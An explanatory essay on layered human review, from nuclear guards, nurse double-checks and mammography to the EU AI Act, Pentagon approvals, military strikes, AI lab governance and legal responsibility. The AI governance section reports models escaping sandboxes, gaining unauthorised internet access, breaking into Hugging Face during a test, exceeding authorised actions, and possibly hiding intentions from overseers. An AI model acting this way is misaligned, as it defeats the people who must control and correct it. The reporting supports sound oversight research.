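The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks extra layers can do harm. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he argued that posting more guards at nuclear sites could make them less safe. He gave three reasons. Backups make a system more complicated, so a single hidden fault can defeat several of them or even cause an accident. People shirk when they think someone else is on watch. And an organisation that feels safer may take more risks, just as drivers with better brakes might go faster. Each new guard is also another person who might help a thief.

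His earlier book, *The Limits of Safety*, gives a disturbing example of a backup that might have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If contact with the radar was lost, the crew could see whether the base had been attacked or had only suffered a communications failure, and report back. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed several miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion, but Sagan points out that a crash onto the base could have cut off contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, as officers expected a Soviet attack to do.

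An accident in northern Iraq in April 1994 shows how people come to rely on each other. The lead pilot of two American F-15 fighters mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied that he could see two helicopters, and the leader took this as agreement that they were Iraqi. Controllers aboard a radar aircraft, who had earlier tracked the Black Hawks, did not intervene. The fighters shot down both helicopters, killing 26 people. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook found that many people helped control the airspace but nobody was clearly responsible for the helicopters.

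The wingman's reply is a good reason to make reviewers state what they have checked. A box marked "confirmed" would hide the difference between "I see two helicopters" and "I have identified two Iraqi helicopters."

These cases show that redundancy can fail, but not how often it does. Both authors studied accidents and near-accidents, so they would have missed cases where a second officer quietly corrected a mistake. They would also have missed deterrence. For example, the two-person rule for nuclear weapons may have kept people from attempting unauthorised launches.

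### What double-checking does in medicine

Hospitals offer better evidence, because nurses give thousands of doses and researchers can count the mistakes. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs. Alain Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies of the practice and found too little evidence to conclude that it reduces errors. Only three of the studies were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association between double-checking and errors, and the third reported only how often nurses carried out the check.

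A study by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) suggests why the results disappoint. Observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these, and nurses usually did one. But the second nurse worked independently in only 36 cases. In nearly all the others, she already knew the first nurse's answer, for instance because he had told her the dose and asked her to confirm it. Checks like these were not clearly associated with fewer errors.

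Nurses made fewer errors when they asked for a second check that the rules didn't require. People may check more carefully when they choose to, or careful nurses may ask for more checks. The study can't separate these explanations.

In a simulation with deliberate mistakes, Amy Douglass and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned nurses to work with or without a second checker. All of the pairs noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54 per cent of the single checkers. Only 9 per cent of the single checkers caught a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 33 per cent of the pairs. Two equally skilled checkers working independently would be expected to catch the wrong vial about 79 per cent of the time and the wrong dose about 17 per cent of the time, so these pairs did at least that well. However, the experiment had only 43 pairs of nurses, so the estimates are very rough, and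 nurses in a simulation may expect planted mistakes.

The clearest success comes from breast screening. In much of Europe two radiologists read each mammogram, and when they disagree, a third reader or a discussion decides. Paul Taylor and Henry Potts (2008) combined the results of many studies and found that this arrangement detects slightly more cancers than a single reader and recalls slightly fewer healthy women, as the two-out-of-three rule predicts. Radiologists can read the same image separately, and later biopsies show who was right. An officer who approves strikes rarely gets such evidence afterward.

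A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested whether software could decide which scans needed a second reader. In the group that used AI, two radiologists read each scan with a risk score in the highest range, and one radiologist read each of the others. Radiologists in this group found 338 cancers, compared with 262 under ordinary double reading, and did about 44 per cent less reading. They did not recall many more healthy women. They could also see the areas the software had marked as suspicious, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much from the sorting. Still, it is strong evidence against giving every case the same number of layers.

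Sagan's warning therefore holds fairly well when the second person hears the first person's answer before checking it, but it doesn't hold when the two work separately and there is a plan for handling disagreement.

### Two people for one face: Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also lists automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

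None of these conditions specifies what share of errors an overseer must catch. A position paper, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that staff have attended a course on automation bias. Finding out whether staff resist that bias requires a test with planted errors, like the one for baggage screeners.

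The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their physical features, such as a camera that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on the identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This is the f² arrangement, with a confirmation rule at each step.

However, separate verifications are not necessarily independent. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows one of the two verifiers to be the person operating the system, and adds that automatic logs of the two verifications may be enough (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*). It also says the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. A log could record two confirmations without showing whether the second person looked at anything beyond the first person's answer. Two people who compare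 the same blurred image with the same passport photo may also both be misled by a resemblance.

Police in Detroit made a mistake of this kind in January 2020, when they arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched a frame of a shop's security video to his driving licence photo. As a second check, a security contractor picked him out of six photographs. But she had watched the same video and had not seen the theft itself, so she could tell the detective only that Williams looked like the man in the video, which the software had already found. He spent about 30 hours in custody. The department later agreed not to arrest people based only on a face match followed directly by a photo line-up.

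Article 14 has an exception that covers the areas where such arrests are most likely. Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement, but only if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, and the rest of Article 14 would still apply. An exception can be justified, for example when officers are looking for a kidnapped child and a second verifier would take an hour to reach. A narrower text could have allowed one person to act in an emergency and required the second check before the suspect was held overnight.

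The requirement is not yet in force. Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the start for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new date, but some recent work, including the review by Chaturvedi and colleagues, still uses the old one. Even after it takes effect, Article 14 won't govern air strikes, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text at ETO AGORA.

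### When refusing takes more work than approving

In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, Hegseth told Pentagon officials to speed up approvals for equipment that detects or stops drones, and to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Under his corrected copy, dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's centre for counter-drone work (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

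The November corrections remove a role that the September text gave to a deputy general counsel for the programme office that oversees unmanned systems. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. A footnote lists no other change, so the rest of the September policy appears to stand.

That policy requires a signed explanation for every refusal. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that each approval step must also have a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for escalation. If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. The memorandum covers permission to have a working laser at the base, and a commander still has to decide whether to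 fire it. The official announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, says the rules on when troops may use the equipment against a drone have not changed.

The inspector general found that a large percentage of installations lacked approval to operate counter-drone systems, and that the paperwork differed drastically between services (DefenseScoop (2026)). A safety official may expect blame if a laser he approved blinds a pilot, but none if a base goes undefended because his review took a year. If that fear makes him double the weight he gives to the harm of a wrong approval, his threshold in the strike example rises from 0.95 to 38/39, or about 0.974, and he will refuse some requests that he ought to approve.

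The memorandum pushes him the other way. Let k be what refusing costs the reviewer himself, in the work of writing an explanation and the discomfort of defending it to a task force whose purpose is to get the equipment into use. He now prefers to approve when pB − (1 − p)H is greater than −k, which gives

p > (H − k)/(H + B)

If H is 19B and refusing feels as bad to the reviewer as losing 2B, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.85. At 0.85, an approval has an expected value of −2B, so he approves something he should expect to do net harm in order to avoid the trouble of refusing. The size of k determines whether the memorandum corrects the old bias or replaces it with a new one. Nobody has published figures on this, and the policy is only a few months old.

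It is sensible to require reviewers to explain refusals. A written explanation lets a commander fix the fault or show that the reviewer has misunderstood the request, and a reviewer who can't explain a refusal should probably reconsider it. But reviewers don't have to explain approvals, which makes approving easier. If approvals also needed a short signed explanation, both answers would take about the same effort, and investigators would have a record to read after an accident.

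Escalation after 30 days is better than automatic approval, which would let untested equipment through whenever an office was short of staff, or automatic refusal, which would reward offices for ignoring requests. But the escalated file goes to the office of the man who wrote that the protection of bases "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". Officials can guess that he prefers approval, and some will approve on day 29, before the file reaches his office.

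The memorandum also removes some layers. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and officials must use approvals that others have already given. This saves a lot of work, but one service's mistake can spread to all of them. If each review misses a certain fault 30 per cent of the time, four independent reviews would all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. Much therefore depends on what officials count as the same use, because a laser that is safe on an empty desert range may not be safe a few miles from an airport.

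The policy's interim approvals are easier to defend. When tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials may approve equipment for a limited time or under conditions. Because they can withdraw such an approval before much goes wrong, H is smaller, which justifies a lower threshold.

### A design for one strike

Suppose targeting software marks a building as a weapons store, as in the example at the start. The building will still be there tomorrow, so there is time for a proper review.

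1. An analyst examines the software's evidence. If she agrees, she writes down what she thinks the building is, how sure she is, and which facts she has checked herself.
2. A second analyst, from another unit, receives the coordinates in a batch with those of ordinary buildings nearby. He doesn't know which one the software marked or what the first analyst thought. He works from recent imagery that the software hasn't processed, together with public maps and lists of schools and clinics, and records what each building is.
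3. If the two agree that it is a weapons store, the file goes to the legal adviser and then the commander. If they disagree, a third analyst looks for new evidence about the point in dispute, and the strike can't go ahead without it.
4. Any sign of a school, hospital or shelter sends the file to a higher commander, however low the casualty estimate. So does a written objection from the lawyer.
5. The commander signs a short explanation whether she approves or refuses. If she doesn't answer within a set time, the file passes to a named deputy, and if he doesn't answer either, there is no strike.
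6. An approval expires after a few hours. Just before the attack, the crew or the operations centre checks for civilians and for any change in the building, and either of them can stop the strike.

Most of the protection comes from the second step, which takes one analyst perhaps an hour. Hiding the software's choice among ordinary buildings stops the second analyst from simply confirming it, and his separate sources give him a chance to notice an error that the first file doesn't show. If both analysts are as good as the reviewers in the table and work independently, about one in ten wrong proposals will reach the commander with two endorsements. She should know that number so that she doesn't treat two endorsements as proof.

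The design will also hold up some lawful strikes, because at least one analyst would raise a doubt in about one in ten correct proposals. If the target is a building, this mostly means a day's delay while someone finds better evidence, but the second step may take too long if the target is a missile launcher about to leave. A commander could define a narrow class of targets in advance, such as launchers in open country, that get a shorter review, and keep the full review for anything in a town.

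Headquarters can also test whether the analysts work independently by planting errors, in training files only. Suppose it plants 200 and each analyst misses 60. If they work independently, both should miss about 18 of the same errors. If they both miss the same 50, the correlation between their misses, r, is about 0.76, and the second analyst is adding very little. Headquarters should then find out whether he has been seeing the first analyst's notes, or whether his supposedly separate imagery comes from the same source as hers.

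## Who can stop the training or release of a dangerous AI system?

In most cases, only the company building an AI system can stop its training or release. At OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, executives decide whether to train or release a model, and each board has some power to intervene. In late 2026, both companies let outsiders examine their work much more closely, but they can only report what they find. The European Commission can take a model off the market, but only in Europe.

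### What a developer can take back

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can copy the model, run it and try to remove its safeguards. The developer can't recall the copies, so publication isn't exactly reversible under Waghmare and Sufi's test.

When a developer hosts a model, it keeps the weights and customers send requests to its computers. The developer can therefore withdraw the model, restrict who uses it or add a filter. These measures can't undo a theft already committed with the model's help, but they can make further thefts harder.

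Suppose a model has a flaw that does the same harm every day, and the developer discovers it after 20 days. Withdrawing a hosted model limits the harm to those 20 days. If the developer had published the weights, people might use them for two years, which would do 36.5 times as much harm. If the harm of 20 days equals the benefit of releasing a safe model, then under the threshold formula from the first section, the developer must be 50 per cent sure that the model is safe before hosting it, but about 97 per cent sure before publishing its weights. Published weights can also bring benefits for longer, which would lower the second figure. Still, it often makes sense to host a model first and publish its weights later if nothing has gone wrong.

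Developers can pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy. But a model can do damage before its release, so a review held only at that point can come too late. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, partly allows for stopping the training or release of a dangerous model. OpenAI may not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

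### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

The rules were slightly different in the first version of the framework, which OpenAI published in December 2023, weeks after its board dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. Executives would decide on releases, but the board could overrule them, as Entrepreneur reported. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the chief executive appointed the members of the advisory group for one-year terms, so anyone who advised him to stop a profitable release depended on him for reappointment.

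OpenAI created the board committee in May 2024 and later made it independent of management, under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. As Peters reported in The Verge, the committee can delay a launch over safety concerns. This power amounts to a veto. But OpenAI wrote that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee therefore hears about a model from the people who want to release it, and could miss any problems they missed.

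The public can't tell how often the committee has used its veto. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed until the company had reduced a risk, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped one.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff reported on what a model could do, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether its safeguards were good enough. Before a release, the two had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect most of Anthropic's directors, but they did not need approval from either. The Trust could respond to a reckless decision by changing the board, but that would be a slow way to stop a release that was a week away.

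In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

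The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it and the world may be no safer. But a company has the least freedom to pause when the race is closest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a significant lead may be rare.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the new policy gave the board and the Trust a larger role by requiring both to approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic's own model adds to what already exists. Marginal risk can be a misleading measure. Suppose five companies offer models that could each help someone make the same weapon. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker can use another, so each company can truthfully claim that its own model adds almost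 nothing, even though the five models together create the whole risk. Anthropic's reports must also assess overall risk, so the directors and trustees should at least see both assessments.

In April 2026, version 3.2 let the Trust ask for outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. A trustee who doubts what the executives wrote can therefore get a second opinion.

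Other developers have similar policies. Under the policy Google DeepMind published in February 2025, plans for managing a dangerous model went to internal councils for approval, including its AGI Safety Council. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the right safeguards are ready. A company can revise these promises, as Anthropic did.

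### Three decisions at OpenAI

In August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources into safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, the kind meant to prepare its latest models for deployment.

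On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

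It is hard to establish who made these decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that "we" pause training or hold back models when they need more time to meet the company's standards, and that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. Executives probably decided, since the framework gives them that power, but the paper doesn't say whether the advisory group recommended any of the three decisions or whether the committee had to insist on them. If the executives followed the group's advice, the review process worked as OpenAI designed it, but if the committee had to overrule them, its veto worked after the earlier reviews had failed.

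Both training pauses came after a model had escaped its limits, so they are evidence that OpenAI can react to an accident. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that its reviews can prevent one, because the company acted on test results before the release. Outsiders can't calculate what share of dangerous models the reviews catch, because they hear about the stops OpenAI announces but may never hear about a warning that executives rejected.

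OpenAI has since moved towards a confirmation rule for training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become "safety cases", the detailed, evidence-backed arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release to customers.

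OpenAI has also built a system it calls a Control Room. ITHome reported that the system can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. OpenAI put the control into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch. But someone has to send the command, and they may see no reason to if a model hides its intentions.

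### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. His main reasons were to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning that it acts in line with human intentions, according to the passage of his essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it different from OpenAI's training pauses. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if progress is too slow, and that smaller research projects have continued.

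Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The post is right about who decides, and the same objection applies to every voluntary pause. The objection about the dates is weaker than it sounds, because the post itself notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and that a false statement there would carry legal risk. Outside evaluators working inside the company might also be able to check whether training has begun.

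Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt. Many projects could plausibly be classified either way, since a method for finding a model's mistakes can also help make the model more capable.

### Inspectors inside the companies

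The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its own models, an internal team checks whether the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board receives reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

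The accord resembles the layered reviews described earlier, but it lacks some of their most important details. It is voluntary and doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The auditor can find a fault but can't order a halt. A board committee with a duty to get faults fixed might halt a release if its company gives it the power.

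Anthropic has given its evaluators more access than the accord requires. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or the design of its models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

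In November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

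The condition for staff interviews is stricter. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that a manager ignored her warning about a training run, and there is no written record of her conversation with the manager. If OpenAI declines to confirm her account, Apollo can't publish it, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

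Developers also choose their own evaluators, as critics told Reuters. A company could in theory replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. This removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators may still want to be invited back. For reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, the Trust's power to approve the reviewers is a better safeguard.

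Inspection can still make a stop more likely, because directors, customers and legislators can act on published findings. METR has used its access to estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei announced the delay a few weeks later, though there is no evidence that the estimate prompted the announcement.

### Who outside can order a stop

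Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can inspect a general-purpose model and order a stop. It can appoint independent experts to help evaluate the model and demand access, including to source code. Article 93 lets it ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

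The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model covers only sales in Europe, so the developer could continue to train it and sell it elsewhere. The Commission could tell a developer to recall published weights, but nobody could retrieve every copy. Its power to stop a model is therefore much more useful when the model is hosted.

California mostly relies on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company will meet California's and Europe's requirements, and in some cases it covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. In November the state also sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement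 with four firms*). A court can order a company to change how it works, but cases often take years.

The federal government relies on developers to cooperate. In May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made voluntary agreements with several developers to see models before release, as EY described. Under an executive order Trump signed in June, the government asks for a month of early access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026)). A month may be long enough to find a serious flaw, but neither arrangement by itself lets officials block a release.

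| Outsider | Power to inspect | Power to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | Can demand access | Can restrict or withdraw a model in Europe |
| California's attorney general | Can investigate and sue | Needs a court order |
| Federal testers | Depend on the developer's agreement | None under these arrangements |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Depend on terms set with the company | None |
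| METR at Anthropic | Access similar to that of employees | None |

Amodei now wants Congress to fill this gap. His proposed law would block companies from training or deploying models past certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and a regulator could ban a release. Companies would also have to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. That last requirement would cover accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which happened before any customer had received the model.

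## Who answers when a reviewer passes a wrong decision?

A reviewer who makes an honest mistake rarely faces a legal penalty. Criminal law mostly applies to people who knew about a crime or should have known, and people harmed by a judge's ruling usually can't sue the judge. Armies sometimes discipline their members. Sixteen Americans received administrative penalties after a gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, but nobody did after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. Some leniency is reasonable, because a reviewer who approves strikes at 95 per cent certainty will be wrong one time in twenty even if she does her job well. But the people who gave her too little time or information often go unpunished too.

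### Many hands

In a layered review, each person can blame someone else for a wrong decision. After a mistaken military strike, the analyst can say they only proposed it, the lawyer that they only advised on it, and the commander that they relied on both. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible.

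Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that people give up on individual responsibility too early. On the usual view, a person is responsible for an outcome if he helped to cause it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Thompson rejects the excuse, often given by officials, that someone else would have done the same thing if they hadn't, because if it excused one official it would excuse all of them, and nobody would be responsible. He also rejects ignorance as an excuse when a competent official should have expected mistakes of that kind, even if the official couldn't have foreseen the particular one.

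The strength of a reviewer's excuse that his vote changed nothing depends on how many approvals the review requires. If every reviewer must approve, the excuse is false, because any one of them could have stopped the act by refusing. If two of three votes are enough and all three reviewers approve, each can truthfully say that his own vote changed nothing. Thompson would still count each vote as a cause, because it would have been necessary if one of the others had been missing.

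Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a void, several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. A wrong strike usually looks more like fragmented responsibility, since the analyst can answer for the identification, the lawyer for the legal advice, and the commander for acting on both.

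Even so, the individual faults may add up to much less than the harm. If an analyst skipped one check and a commander read one page too quickly, neither fault seems to match the deaths of a hundred children. Thompson accepts this, so he would also appoint named people to look for defects in the organisation and get them fixed. If they failed, others would know whom to blame next time. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, but they often get that knowledge from friends in the organisation they oversee.

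### When the machine chose

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias argues that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does if they can't control it. The operator of an ordinary machine answers for what it does as long as it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. But a machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

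In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers didn't choose that act, its commander couldn't predict it, and it is hard to see how anyone could punish the aircraft. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because someone must be able to answer for each death in a war.

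In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias dismisses human review as a way to close the responsibility gap. The software is meant for places without a pathologist, and a clinic with one to check every result wouldn't need it. Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids the problem for now, but he expects armies to drop it as the pace of battle increases.

Matthias's footnote applies better to a remote clinic than to a military headquarters, which has analysts and uses software to get through more targets. When a reviewer at a headquarters approves a target, the public has a named person to blame, but blaming her is fair only if she had a real chance of noticing the error.

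The responsibility gap is also narrower than Matthias and Sparrow suggest. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. A commander who releases an unpredictable drone over a field can answer for releasing it, even though he can't answer for why it attacked one man and not another, just as a soldier can answer for firing into fog without knowing who is there.

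### The nearest human

Sometimes one person takes too much of the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, however, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that measured the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, decided there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters, and the designers had left out the gauge. Yet within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

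Elaine Herzberg's death in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. A self-driving Uber test car hit her while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls Vasquez a "liability sponge" because prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide while Uber settled with the family. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash without recognising her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever the computer was driving.

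Vasquez did have control, though. She had a brake pedal, and her job was to watch the road. The investigators thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. It was fair to blame her for watching a show. But people are known to be bad at monitoring a machine that almost never fails, and Uber had chosen to rely on one person to do that.

Elish's idea helps to find the people a first account of an accident leaves out. It doesn't predict who will be blamed, because organisations sometimes let the operator take the blame and sometimes protect everyone.

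### What a commander must know and do

In 1945 an American military commission in Manila tried General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had murdered tens of thousands of people in the Philippines. The prosecution charged him with failing to control his men and did not claim that he had ordered the killings. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *In re Yamashita* (1946) that a commander has a duty to take the measures within his power that are appropriate in the circumstances to protect prisoners and civilians. The justices did not weigh the evidence themselves. Yamashita was hanged that February.

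Justice Frank Murphy objected in his dissent that American forces had destroyed Yamashita's communications and then condemned him for losing control of his troops. Murphy called this a charge of "inefficiency". By the same reasoning, a superior who overloads a reviewer with files, or cuts her off from other sources, should not be able to use the resulting mistakes as proof that she was careless.

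Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* gives the modern rule in more detail. A military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if three conditions hold:

- He knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing the crimes or about to.
- He failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or stop them, or to refer them for investigation.
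- The crimes resulted from his failure to exercise proper control.

A civilian superior, such as a minister, can be held responsible only if he knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated them. It is not enough that he should have known. The crimes must also concern activities within his effective responsibility and control.

According to the ICRC, the Red Cross organisation that promotes the law of war, this is not strict liability, because the superior only has to take steps within his power. But he can't avoid liability by failing to stay informed. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted the Congolese leader Jean-Pierre Bemba by three votes to two. They found, among other things, that the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for him to investigate troops he had sent to another country.

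Article 28 of the Rome Statute would rarely apply to a commander who approves a wrong target proposed by software, because it requires a crime by people under his command, and a program can't commit one. If everyone involved honestly believed that a school was a barracks, there may be no war crime, since attacking civilians by mistake generally isn't one. A commander who knew that a tool often marked civilians as targets, and let officers fire without checking, would be at greater legal risk. It remains disputed whether such recklessness is enough for a conviction. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, while the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge.

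The United States and Israel are not members of the court. Their officers therefore answer mainly to their own armed forces.

### Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz for about half an hour, killing at least 42 people. The crew was looking for a Taliban-held building, but the coordinates they received pointed to an open field, so they chose a nearby building that seemed to match the description. They had taken off in a hurry, without the list of protected sites.

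About a minute before firing, the crew sent the coordinates of their new target to a headquarters at Bagram, as a last check. Staff there had the list with the hospital on it, but they had almost no time to use it, and nobody noticed the match.

The military's investigation, released in April 2016, found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but that this was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The military disciplined sixteen people, including a general, with penalties ranging from counselling and retraining to reprimands and removal from command. None faced criminal charges. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an independent inquiry and never got one.

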